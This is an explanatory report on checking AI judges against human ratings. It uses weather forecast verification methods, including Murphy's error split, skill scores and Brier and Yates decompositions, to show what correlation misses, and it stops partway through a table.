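# What correlation with human ratings does not show about an AI judge: average offset and scatter

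## How AI judges are used and how they are checked

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores pieces of text, marks them pass or fail, or compares them. Another language model has usually written the text. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer gives the judge a question, an answer and instructions on what counts as good, and the judge returns a verdict. Companies use these verdicts to compare models and to decide whether to release a new version. Some also run judges on live products to measure the quality of the answers users see.

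People use AI judges mainly because they cost less than human graders. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND Corporation report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call expert human graders the gold standard but slow and expensive. In several of their tests, an AI judge with a single scoring guide matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Older automatic checks, such as string matching, are also cheap, but they miss nuance and fail when an answer uses different words.

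The verdict can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical instructions for scoring and choosing. To score a response, the judge writes out its reasoning and then rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. To choose, it reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one. A pass or fail is often a score with a cutoff. For example, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tests in which the combined scores of several graders must reach a threshold.

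An AI judge is itself a fallible model, so its verdicts need checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and notes, among other faults, that a judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, favour longer answers, or reward fluent but weak reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models sat the written test for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked their papers. Its marks were uniformly higher than the human committee's. The two broadly agreed on style and language, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee had pointed out.

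Researchers usually check an AI judge by having people rate a sample of the same outputs and comparing the two sets of ratings. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal-court judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 random cases. Spearman correlations between their ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.453 to 0.770 across four qualities, and *AppellateGen* concluded that the judge was reliable enough for large-scale use. Narayanan (2026) observes in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that correlation is the common measure. Many papers report only correlation or a rate of agreement.

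### The statistics in a typical validation

A *reference rating* is the human score against which an AI judge is checked. Validating the judge means comparing its scores with these ratings.

The mean of a set of scores is their sum divided by their count. The standard deviation describes how far scores typically are from the mean, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. The scores 4, 4, 8 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, since each is 2 points from 6.

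Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose people rate three answers 2, 4 and 6, and an AI judge rates them 5, 6 and 7. The three points lie on a rising straight line, so the correlation is 1, although the judge matched none of the human ratings.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and then takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If people rate three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a judge gives 1, 2 and 9, Spearman is 1 while Pearson is 0.92. Kendall's version is the share of pairs that people and the judge put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A judge that swaps the top two of three answers agrees with people on the order of two pairs and disagrees on one, so the Kendall correlation is one third.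 Researchers compute all of these correlations either across single outputs (item-level correlation) or across the average scores of whole models (system-level correlation).

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an answer is correct, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5. If two correct answers score 8 and 5 and two wrong ones score 6 and 3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, and AUROC is 0.75.

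A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins. If the judge prefers model X's answer on 14 of 20 questions, X has a win rate of 70%.

Which of these figures a paper reports depends largely on the form of the judge's verdict. Li and colleagues found that papers report Pearson or Spearman correlation for continuous scores, win rates for paired choices, and Cohen's kappa for categories. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

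### Two judges of the same ten answers

Imagine ten answers that people have rated from 0 to 9 on a ten-point scale, and two judges that score all ten.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Lenient judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Erratic judge | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

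The lenient judge scores every answer one point too high. Its mean score is 5.5 and the mean reference rating is 4.5, so it has an *average offset* of +1. The erratic judge has a mean score of 4.5 and therefore no average offset, but each of its scores is off by one or two points. These errors come from *scatter*, the variation in a judge's scores among items that have the same reference rating. The table has only one answer per rating, but if this judge scored fifty answers that people had rated 6, some of its scores would be above 6 and others below. Part of any scatter may be *repeat variation*, the change in score when the same judge scores the same item again.

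The lenient judge has a perfect correlation of 1 on Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. The erratic judge has 0.79 on Pearson and Spearman and 0.6 on Kendall. If a rating of 5 or more counts as a true case, AUROC is 1 for the lenient judge and 0.88 for the erratic one.

If the pass mark is 5, people pass five of the ten answers and the lenient judge passes six. The erratic judge also passes five, so its pass rate matches people's, but it passes an answer that people rated 4 and fails one that they rated 5. If the task is instead to pick the single best answer, the lenient judge picks the correct one, while the erratic judge picks the one people rated second best.

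There is a good argument for preferring the lenient judge, because subtracting one point from its scores makes them match the human ratings exactly, while no adjustment of the scale can remove the erratic judge's scatter. Correlation measures how well a judge could match human ratings after such a correction. But a correlation of 1 is compatible with an offset of zero, one point or three, so someone has to measure the offset separately before subtracting it.

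### When the number matters and when the order is enough

Whether an offset does harm depends on how the score is used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, names uses in which the absolute score has consequences: placing students in classes, applying pass/fail thresholds, and tracking progress over time on dashboards.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, then among the strongest, on marking 224 real answers from high-school mathematics exams. The most accurate model gave the same mark as a human expert on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two points or more on 26.3%. A second human marker, who marked 50 of the answers, gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of them and was never off by two points or more.

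Pass rates also depend on the judge's actual scores. Threads, Meta's social network, has a feature called Dear Algo that lets users ask for more or less of a topic in their feed. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a judge score 20 candidate posts per request from 0 to 1 and counted those scoring at least 0.8. The full system produced 7.73 such posts per 20, against 6.61 for a baseline with a different rule for choosing topic tags. If the judge had scored every post slightly higher, both counts could have risen without changing its ranking of the posts. The 0.8 cutoff came from an earlier product review and was not set using human labels, so the researchers call the result "judge-qualified yield" and do not present it as human-confirmed relevance. They also state that neither agreement nor system-level correlation calibrates a numeric score or a new cutoff. To get a figure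 backed by human labels, they tested the judge at the exact setting in question. In a blinded audit of 300 pairs of requests and posts, of which 296 were usable, people confirmed 94.4% of the judge's "Relevant" labels.

Tracking scores over time also requires that a given score mean the same thing each time. Anthropic recommends regression tests, which a working system should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that a falling score indicates that something has broken. When a model does the grading, that conclusion is safe only if the grader's standard has not changed.

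Other uses need only the order of the scores. Someone choosing the best of several answers, or ranking models, is unaffected if every score is a point too high. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, tested two judges with alternative sets of instructions. The scale of the scores changed, but the rankings correlated above 0.9. Such a change should have little effect on choosing among solutions, but a pass mark of 7 set under the old instructions would no longer represent the same standard.

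Even when only the ranking matters, a correlation computed across all prompts can overstate how well a judge ranks answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used a judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference labels, but its picks captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

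A judge can also have a small average offset and still rank work poorly. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges shown marked sample essays gave 55 physics scripts marks close to the human scale, but their rank correlation with the human marks was only about 0.1. Such a judge might be useful for estimating a class average, but it could not rank the students.

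### Why weather forecasting is the comparison

Weather services have long dealt with this problem. A forecaster issues a number and can compare it with the outcome within a day or so, which produces many pairs like those of a judge's score and a reference rating. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast checking, traced disputes over forecast quality back to the British storm warnings of the early 1860s. Methods for settling these disputes received little attention before about 1880. In 1884, a US Army sergeant named Finley published results from an experimental programme of tornado forecasts.

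Later forecasters came to distrust any single measure of quality. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, checked 590 forecasts of the daily high in Oklahoma City. Predicting that each day would be as warm as the day before gave an average offset within 0.15°F of zero, because the warm and cold misses cancelled out, but the typical miss was 6.62°F. The local forecast office had a worse average offset, 0.49°F too warm, but typically missed by only 2.80°F.

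Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness in a forecast: consistency with the forecaster's own judgment, quality (how well forecasts match what happened) and value to the people who use them. He divided quality into attributes. The table uses the nine attributes listed on *Forecast verification*, a website run by meteorologists, though Brooks and Doswell count ten.

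| Attribute | Meaning for a forecast | Counterpart for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Mean forecast against mean observation | Average offset |
| Association | Strength of the linear relationship with observations | Pearson correlation |
| Accuracy | Closeness of individual forecasts to observations | Typical gap between score and reference rating |
| Skill | Accuracy relative to a baseline forecast | Improvement over giving every answer the average rating |
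| Reliability | Match between a forecast value and the average outcome when forecasters issue it | Whether answers with a score of 7 have a mean reference rating of 7 |
| Resolution | Difference in outcomes between different forecasts | Whether answers scored 8 and answers scored 4 differ in reference rating |
| Sharpness | Tendency to forecast extreme values | Spread of the judge's scores along the scale |
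| Discrimination | Difference in forecasts between different outcomes | Whether good and bad answers get different scores |
| Uncertainty | Variability of the observations | Variability of the reference ratings |

The website gives an invented example in which a year of rain forecasts was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. A baseline of forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%. The forecasts were wrong on 61 days and the baseline on 105, so the forecasts made 42% fewer errors. This reduction, written as 0.42, is a *skill score*, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline.

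Correlation measures association, which is one row of the table. DTC's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a guide from a US centre that tests weather models, warns that one or two attributes are usually not enough to understand a forecast, and that correcting one can make another worse. Forecasters have also shown that error can be split exactly into parts, some of which correlation does not reflect.

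Forecasters mostly treat their observations as true, which is harmless as long as a thermometer's errors are much smaller than a forecast's. The comparison with forecasting is weaker here because human ratings are often less reliable than thermometer readings. In the physics study, the human marks gave an extremely unstable ranking of the essays.

The word "reliability" in the table often causes confusion. Forecasters use it to mean calibration, and Brooks and Doswell give the two terms as synonyms, but test designers use it to mean that a second measurement would give the same result. Sunkavalli describes a measure of the second kind, in which a judge scores the same essay again, as "consistency, not correctness". If the lenient judge gives the same ten scores on every run, a test designer would call it perfectly reliable, while a forecaster would find it unreliable at every point on the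 scale.

In this report, *calibration* is the agreement between a judge's scores and the average outcome at each score, and *repeatability* is how closely a judge's scores on a second run match those on the first. *Average offset* is what forecasters call "bias" and essay graders call "severity". An offset that changes along the scale, so that weak work scores too high and strong work too low, is a *conditional bias*.

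## Splitting the error of numerical scores

In 1988 Allan Murphy published an exact formula that uses correlation to divide the error of any set of numerical forecasts into three parts. A high correlation guarantees only that one of these parts is small. The same formula applies to an AI judge, with its scores as the forecasts and the reference ratings as the observed weather.

A set of ten temperature forecasts on *Forecast verification*, in degrees Celsius, is enough to show each step.

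| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Observation | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |

The forecasts were 0.8 degrees too warm on average. Their *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between forecast and observation, was 10. Squaring stops warm and cold misses from cancelling out. It also gives large misses extra weight, so the 6-degree miss on day 1 accounts for 36% of the total squared error.

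### The three parts of the error

Let f stand for the forecasts, o for the observations, s_f and s_o for their standard deviations, and r for the Pearson correlation between f and o. Over the ten days, the mean forecast is 15.0 and the mean observation is 14.2. The variances, s_f² and s_o², are 30.2 and 50.76, and r is 0.914.

The derivation starts from a rule that holds for any list of numbers: the average of their squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. Applied to the forecast errors, this gives

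mean squared error = (mean f − mean o)² + variance of the errors

or 10 = 0.64 + 9.36.

The variance of a difference between two quantities depends on how closely they move together:

variance of the errors = s_f² + s_o² − 2·r·s_f·s_o

For the ten days this is 30.2 + 50.76 − 71.6, which again comes to 9.36. Murphy's formula follows from adding r²·s_o² to this expression and subtracting it again. Three of the terms then form a perfect square, (s_f − r·s_o)², and what remains is (1 − r²)·s_o². The full split is

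mean squared error = (mean f − mean o)² + (s_f − r·s_o)² + (1 − r²)·s_o²

or 10 = 0.64 + 1.04 + 8.32.

The 0.64 is the square of the average offset. Murphy called this part unconditional bias, because it is the same for every forecast. Subtracting 0.8 degrees from every forecast removes it.

The 1.04 comes from conditional bias, which depends on whether the forecasts vary by the right amount. Their ideal standard deviation is r times the observations' standard deviation of 7.12 degrees, or 6.51. A forecaster who cannot tell warm days from cold ones should issue the same number every day, since any variation would only add error. The ideal amount of variation rises with the correlation. The ten forecasts have a standard deviation of 5.50, so they vary slightly too little, and moving each one 19% further from their mean removes this part of the error.

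The remaining 8.32 is the residual error. Shifting or stretching the scale cannot reduce it, although a curved adjustment might if the relationship between forecasts and observations is curved. Otherwise the forecaster needs better information or a better way of using it. Residual error measures how much the outcomes vary around a line drawn through the forecasts. Scatter is a related quantity that measures how much the forecasts vary when the outcome is the same, and a different split isolates it.

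The direction of the comparison also affects how conditional bias looks. The *slope* of a set of forecasts is how much they rise, on average, per degree of rise in the observations. It equals r·s_f/s_o, which is 0.71 here. A slope below 1 means that cold days tend to get forecasts that are too warm and hot days forecasts that are too cold. It isn't necessarily a fault, because even the ideal correction raises the slope only to r², or 0.84. For an AI judge, some bunching of scores towards the middle is therefore the right response to limited information, at least if the aim is a small squared error.

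### From error to skill

A skill score compares this error with that of a baseline. The usual baseline here is to forecast the average observation every day, which has a mean squared error of s_o², or 50.76. Dividing the split by this number and subtracting the result from 1 gives

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((mean f − mean o)/s_o)²

For the ten forecasts, the skill is 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013, or about 0.80. Skill can therefore be no higher than the squared correlation, and each kind of bias lowers it. The next table lists changes to the forecasts that leave the correlation at 0.914.

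| Version of the ten forecasts | Average offset, squared | Conditional bias | Residual error | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 0.64 | 1.04 | 8.32 | 10.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 degrees added to each | 33.64 | 1.04 | 8.32 | 43.00 | 0.15 |
| Distance from their mean doubled | 0.64 | 20.04 | 8.32 | 29.00 | 0.43 |
| Best linear correction | 0 | 0 | 8.32 | 8.32 | 0.84 |

Adding 5 degrees to every forecast removes most of the skill. If the average offset grew past 6.4 degrees, the forecasts would be less accurate than the baseline, and a report that gave only the correlation would not show this.

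The two imaginary judges from the previous section show the same thing on a ten-point scale. The lenient judge, one point too high on every answer, has a mean squared error of 1, all of it from the average offset, and a skill of 0.88. If it were three points too high, its skill would be −0.09, and giving every answer the average human rating would be slightly more accurate. The erratic judge has a skill of 0.59 and a mean squared error of 3.4, of which 3.05 is residual and 0.35 is conditional bias. The conditional bias arises because its scores vary as much as the human ratings do, which is too much for a correlation of 0.79.

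Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025) say in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification* that the skill score based on squared error is still a common way to check single-number forecasts. climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, includes Murphy's version, with separate functions for conditional and unconditional bias. Hydrologists call the same score Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, and *Spatial and Temporal Variation of Subseasonal-to-Seasonal (S2S)* splits it into the same three components for US rainfall forecasts from three models.

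Even a complete skill score can mislead if it pools very different cases. Richling and colleagues constructed an example with two groups of equal size, one with a baseline mean squared error of 0.26 and the other with 2.70. Raising skill from 0.15 to 0.58 in the group with the smaller baseline error raised overall skill only from 0.09 to 0.13. A similar gain in the other group, from 0.08 to 0.54, raised overall skill to 0.51. If a judge's baseline is the average human rating for each task, its pooled skill will mostly reflect the tasks on which human ratings vary most.

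### Potential skill and the anomaly correlation

Weather services long used the *anomaly correlation* as a headline measure of forecast quality. Ordinary correlation overstates the quality of a forecast covering a whole year, because even a poor forecast predicts warmer weather in July than in January. Forecasters therefore subtract the climate average for the place and date from both forecast and observation, then correlate the differences, called anomalies. Landesberg found a similar problem with an AI judge, where differences between prompts inflated the overall correlation.

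The anomaly correlation has a centred and an uncentred version. Only the centred version subtracts the average anomaly from each set, so a constant offset does not affect it. With a climate average of 14 degrees, the ten forecasts have an uncentred anomaly correlation of 0.904. Adding 5 degrees to each forecast lowers it to 0.64, while the centred version stays at 0.914. *Forecast verification* states that the measure is not sensitive to bias, but this is true only of the centred version.

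Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, split a skill score into the anomaly correlation, the two kinds of bias, and a term for the difference between the long-term climate and the average weather during the test. They concluded that the squared anomaly correlation measures potential skill, not actual skill. *Potential skill* is the skill forecasts would have after the best linear correction.

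They then applied the split to a small sample of one- to ten-day forecasts from a medium-range weather model. The model forecast geopotential height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to a given level. Beyond about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. Murphy and Epstein described this loss as the penalty for keeping weather features in the forecast when they were no longer predictable.

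Murphy's formula explains why this penalty grows with time. If a model has no average offset and its forecasts always vary as much as the real weather (s_f = s_o), its skill is r² − (r − 1)² = 2r − 1.

| Correlation | Potential skill (r²) | Actual skill (2r − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.40 |

At high correlations the difference hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.5 the model is no more accurate than the climate average, and below that it is less accurate. This agrees with a rule of thumb from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) that a forecast with an anomaly correlation of 50% has as large an error as one based on the climate average. ECMWF puts the limit of useful skill for the largest weather patterns at 60%.

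The same calculation applies to an AI judge that spreads its scores as widely as human raters do. If its Pearson correlation with them is 0.4, its squared error is 20% larger than if it gave every answer the average human rating, even with no average offset. Its scores still carry some information, and shrinking them towards the mean would give it a skill of 0.16.

### What forecasters have to report

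Murphy returned to the subject in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* (1995), which sets out what correlation and its square do and do not measure about a forecast's performance. Other meteorologists have warned against relying on these two measures. *Artificial Skill and Validation in Meteorological Forecasting* gives an example in which the observations are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the predictions are 52, 54, 56 and so on. The squared correlation is 1, but the paper calls the model that made these predictions useless. It notes that mean squared error avoids this problem.

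ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* makes it mandatory to report the mean error and the root mean square error, as well as the anomaly correlation, for most variables in its global weather forecasts.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, goes further for forecasts of the coming months and seasons. Its 2007 *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires forecasting centres to report the skill score and its three components at each point of a global grid. The components are the correlation, the ratio of forecast to observed variation, and the average bias. WMO explains that people who use these forecasts to make regional or local ones can then adjust or weight them. According to the same text, a forecast needs a correlation of at least about 0.5 to beat the climate average when its variation matches the observed variation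 and it has no overall bias. WMO (2023), a later edition of the rules that WMO updated in 2024, still requires the score "and its three-term decomposition" for the grid points.

WMO's experts have disagreed about whether to calculate these terms before or after correcting the forecasts. WMO's *Meeting of the Lead Centres on Verification for Long-Range Forecasts* (2003), the report of an expert meeting in Montreal, recommends showing the terms after correction. The group reasoned that results for raw forecasts help model developers but are of little use to people who receive the forecasts. It acknowledged that after correction the bias would normally be close to zero and the ratio of variances close to one. The 2007 text asks centres to use raw forecasts instead.

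Users of AI judges face the same choice. A company that corrects its judge's scores before using them needs to know the error of the corrected scores, while one that uses the raw scores needs the error terms for those.

### The case for ignoring calibration

Some forecasters want a score that leaves bias out. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, argue for one in solar power forecasting, where researchers commonly compare forecasts by their root mean square error. They object that this practice favours forecasts designed to minimise squared error over equally good ones designed for another purpose.

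The two aims can call for different forecasts from the same information. Suppose a solar plant has a one-in-three chance of producing 0 kilowatts tomorrow and a two-in-three chance of producing 90. The mean, 60, has the smallest expected squared error. The median, 90, has the smallest expected absolute error, which counts a miss of 30 as three times as bad as a miss of 10. A forecast of 90 has a higher expected squared error than a forecast of 60, but that does not make it a worse forecast.

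Mayer and Yang point out that the main statistical difference between the two kinds of forecast lies in their bias and variance. Correlation is unaffected by either, so they built a skill score from it:

potential skill = 1 − √((1 − r²) / (1 − γ²))

Here γ is the correlation between what is observed when a forecast is made and what is observed at the time it predicts. It measures how well one could predict by assuming that conditions will stay the same. The baseline is the best mixture of that assumption and the long-term average, which *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* notes is more accurate than either alone. The version for mean squared error has no square root. If earlier observations don't help, γ is 0 and that version reduces to r², the potential skill in Murphy's split.

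They tested the score on a full year of day-ahead solar power forecasts, at 15-minute intervals, from 32,400 variants of a physical model. The variant with the smallest squared error had an actual skill of 36.13%, and the one with the smallest absolute error had 33.65%. They considered this gap significant because even the worst variant had a skill of 27.26%. The two variants had almost the same potential skill, at 36.42% and 36.07%.

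A similar argument applies to choosing an AI judge, whose scale can shift with its instructions. A developer who plans to correct the scores would do better to compare judges by potential skill than to reject one whose scores run high.

Mayer and Yang acknowledge that forecasts with a large bias, or far too much or too little variation, "also seem skillful" on their measure. For this reason, several of the solar variants had high potential skill despite large actual errors. Mayer and Yang therefore present the score as a measure of what forecasts could achieve after a proper correction. They also reject an earlier proposal to use Spearman correlation itself as a skill score, because it includes no baseline and so can't be compared between easy and difficult datasets.

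Their argument also applies to the predictions of 52, 54 and 56. These are useless if taken at face value, but subtracting 50 and halving the result makes each one exactly right.

Such a correction requires observations, and with few of them it may not help. Suppose a forecaster finds the best linear correction from nine of the ten temperature forecasts, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this for each day in turn. The mean squared error is 14.9, or 11.6 if the forecaster subtracts only the average offset of the other nine days. Both are worse than the 10 of the uncorrected forecasts, because the original biases were small and nine days are too few to estimate them well. If the forecasts had been 5 degrees warmer, the two methods would still have given 14.9 and 11.6, but the error without correction would have been 43. A potential skill of 0.84 is therefore an upper limit, and how close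 a forecaster can get to it depends on the size of the bias and how much data there is to estimate it.

### Applying the split to human judgment

Murphy's split shows how much error is residual but not where it comes from. Stewart and Lusk (1994) addressed that question for forecasts that people make by judgment in *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*. They divided skill into seven components and reviewed research on each. Two are Murphy's conditional and unconditional bias, and the other five account for the correlation. The table adds a counterpart for an AI judge.

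| Component | Question about a human forecaster | Question about an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | How predictable is the weather? | How far do human ratings depend on the answer and not on chance? |
| Fidelity of the information system | How accurate are the data the forecaster sees? | Does the judge see everything the human raters saw? |
| Match between environment and forecaster | Does the forecaster give each clue the right weight? | Does the judge weigh accuracy, style and length as people do? |
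| Reliability of information acquisition | Does the forecaster read the same data the same way each time? | Does the judge notice the same features on each run? |
| Reliability of information processing | Do the same clues lead to the same forecast? | Do the same features lead to the same score? |
| Conditional bias | Do the forecasts vary too much or too little? | Are the scores too spread out or too bunched? |
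| Unconditional bias | Are the forecasts too high or too low on average? | Is there an average offset? |

"Reliability" here means repeatability, as it does in test design. A forecaster or judge that lacks it will correlate less with the outcome, because part of the variation in its scores is random. Averaging an AI judge's scores over several runs reduces this random part and can raise the correlation, but it doesn't change any average offset.

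## Splitting the error of probabilities, and the meaning of scatter

People often check an AI judge against a yes/no outcome, such as whether an answer was correct. If the judge scores from 0 to 1, they can treat its score as the probability that the answer is good, like a forecaster's 70% chance of rain.

The usual measure of error for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

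Suppose a judge scores ten answers, of which people consider five good and five bad.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the good answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Squared error (outcome 1) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Scores of the bad answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Squared error (outcome 0) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The squared errors add up to 1.04, so the Brier score is 0.104.

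### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973, fifteen years before his formula for numerical forecasts, Murphy split the Brier score by grouping together all forecasts with the same value. Let N be the number of forecasts, n_k the number with the value f_k, and o_k the share of those for which the event happened. The *base rate*, o, is the share of all N cases in which it happened. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

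The first sum is reliability, which forecasters use to mean calibration. It compares each forecast value with how often the event followed, and a lower figure is better, despite the name. If it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, those days add nothing to the sum.

The second sum is *resolution*, which measures how much the outcomes in each group differ from the base rate. Higher resolution lowers, and so improves, the Brier score. The last term, uncertainty, is the variance of the outcomes and does not depend on the forecasts. It equals the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate.

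The ten answers fall into six groups, one for each different score. The three answers with a score of 0.8 were all good, so they add 3 × (0.8 − 1)², or 0.12, to the first sum before the division by ten. Over all six groups, reliability is 0.104. Every group is either all good or all bad, so resolution is 0.25, the most it can be here. Uncertainty is also 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.104 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.104. By this account, the judge's whole error is miscalibration. Anyone who knew its record could remove the error by replacing scores of 0.7 and above with 1 and the others with 0.

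Resolution can be high even when higher scores go with less likely outcomes. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a paper on judging probability forecasts, imagines two stock analysts who always give either a 20% or a 70% chance that a price will rise. When analyst A says 20%, prices rise 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, they rise 70% of the time. When B says 20%, prices always rise, and when B says 70%, they never do. If each analyst uses the two forecasts equally often, A has a Brier score of 0.185 and B has a much worse score of 0.565. Yet B has perfect resolution, and Yates notes that an investor could make a fortune by doing the opposite of what B's forecasts suggest. The investor would first need to see enough of B's record to know that the forecasts are reversed.

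Uncertainty matters when comparing forecasters who faced different cases. In another of Yates's examples, one diagnostician has a Brier score of 0.13 and another 0.23, but 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second, so only the second diagnostician did better than the base rate.

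### Yates's split: offset, slope and scatter

J. Frank Yates, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed a split that does not group the forecasts by value. It starts from the expansion that also underlies Murphy's 1988 formula:

Brier score = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts + (mean forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance

The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The variance of the outcomes, v, is base rate × (1 − base rate). The *slope* is the mean forecast when the event happened minus the mean forecast when it did not. With only two possible outcomes, the covariance equals slope × v.

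The variance of the forecasts has two parts. One is slope² × v, the variance they would have if every good answer got the good answers' mean score and every bad answer got the bad answers' mean. The rest is *scatter*, the variance of the scores within each outcome, averaged over all the answers. Substituting these gives

Brier score = v + (mean forecast − base rate)² + slope²·v + scatter − 2·slope·v

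For the ten answers, the mean score is 0.6 and the base rate is 0.5, so the average offset is 0.1. The good answers average 0.8 and the bad ones 0.4, so the slope is 0.4. In each group, two scores are 0.1 from the group's mean and three equal it, so the scatter is 0.02/5, or 0.004. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.004 − 0.20 = 0.104, which matches the result of direct addition.

Three of the terms combine into v(1 − slope)², which leaves a shorter version:

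Brier score = offset² + v(1 − slope)² + scatter

or 0.104 = 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.004. Most of this judge's error arises because its scores for good and bad answers are only 0.4 apart, when a perfect judge's would be 1 apart.

Yates called the match between the mean forecast and the base rate *calibration-in-the-large*, and the squared offset "reliability-in-the-large". *Calibration-in-the-small* is the match at each separate forecast value, which Murphy's reliability term measures. The offset can look unimportant because the formula squares it. Here an offset of ten percentage points accounts for less than a tenth of the Brier score, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the judge to estimate the share of good answers. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the squared offset will often be close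 to zero. Reporting the offset itself, with its sign, is clearer.

Yates applied the split to forecasts from 38 students and academics, who gave probabilities for 20 college basketball games. The home team won 65% of the games. Always saying 65% would have scored 0.2275, and only nine people did better. The table shows three of the forecasters.

| Forecaster | Average offset | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
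|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −0.160 | 0.280 | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| One place above the median | −0.150 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.243 |
| Worst | −0.118 | −0.075 | 0.092 | 0.369 |

Choosing by offset alone would have picked the worst of the three forecasters, which had the smallest offset. The best forecaster had the largest offset and far more scatter than the middle one, but was much better at telling home wins from home losses.

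A forecaster should not try to minimise every term in the original formula. Forecast variance adds to the error, but a forecaster can eliminate it only by giving the same forecast every time, which also eliminates the useful covariance. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) therefore regroups the terms into three that can never be negative: the squared offset, the squared difference between the two standard deviations, and a term that is zero only when the correlation is 1. For the ten answers, these are 0.010, 0.084 and 0.010. The paper concludes that forecasts should vary as much as outcomes do, which is correct only for a perfect forecaster. When the correlation is below 1, the error is smallest if forecasts vary less than outcomes, as Murphy's 1988 formula shows.

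### Where scatter comes from

In his 1982 paper, Yates used "scatter" only informally and called the quantity "excess" forecast variance. Yates, Zhu and colleagues made "scatter" a formal term in *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1989) and gave two causes of it. A person may either be inconsistent or consistently rely on clues that have little to do with the outcome. An AI judge's scatter can arise in the same two ways. Its score may change from one run to the next (repeat variation), or it may consistently reward something irrelevant, such as length. Averaging several runs reduces only the repeat variation.

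Yates and colleagues gave 29 general-knowledge questions to 62 people in China, mostly students, and 44 American students. Each person chose one of two answers and gave the probability that the choice was right. The table shows the median for each group.

| | Chinese group | American group |
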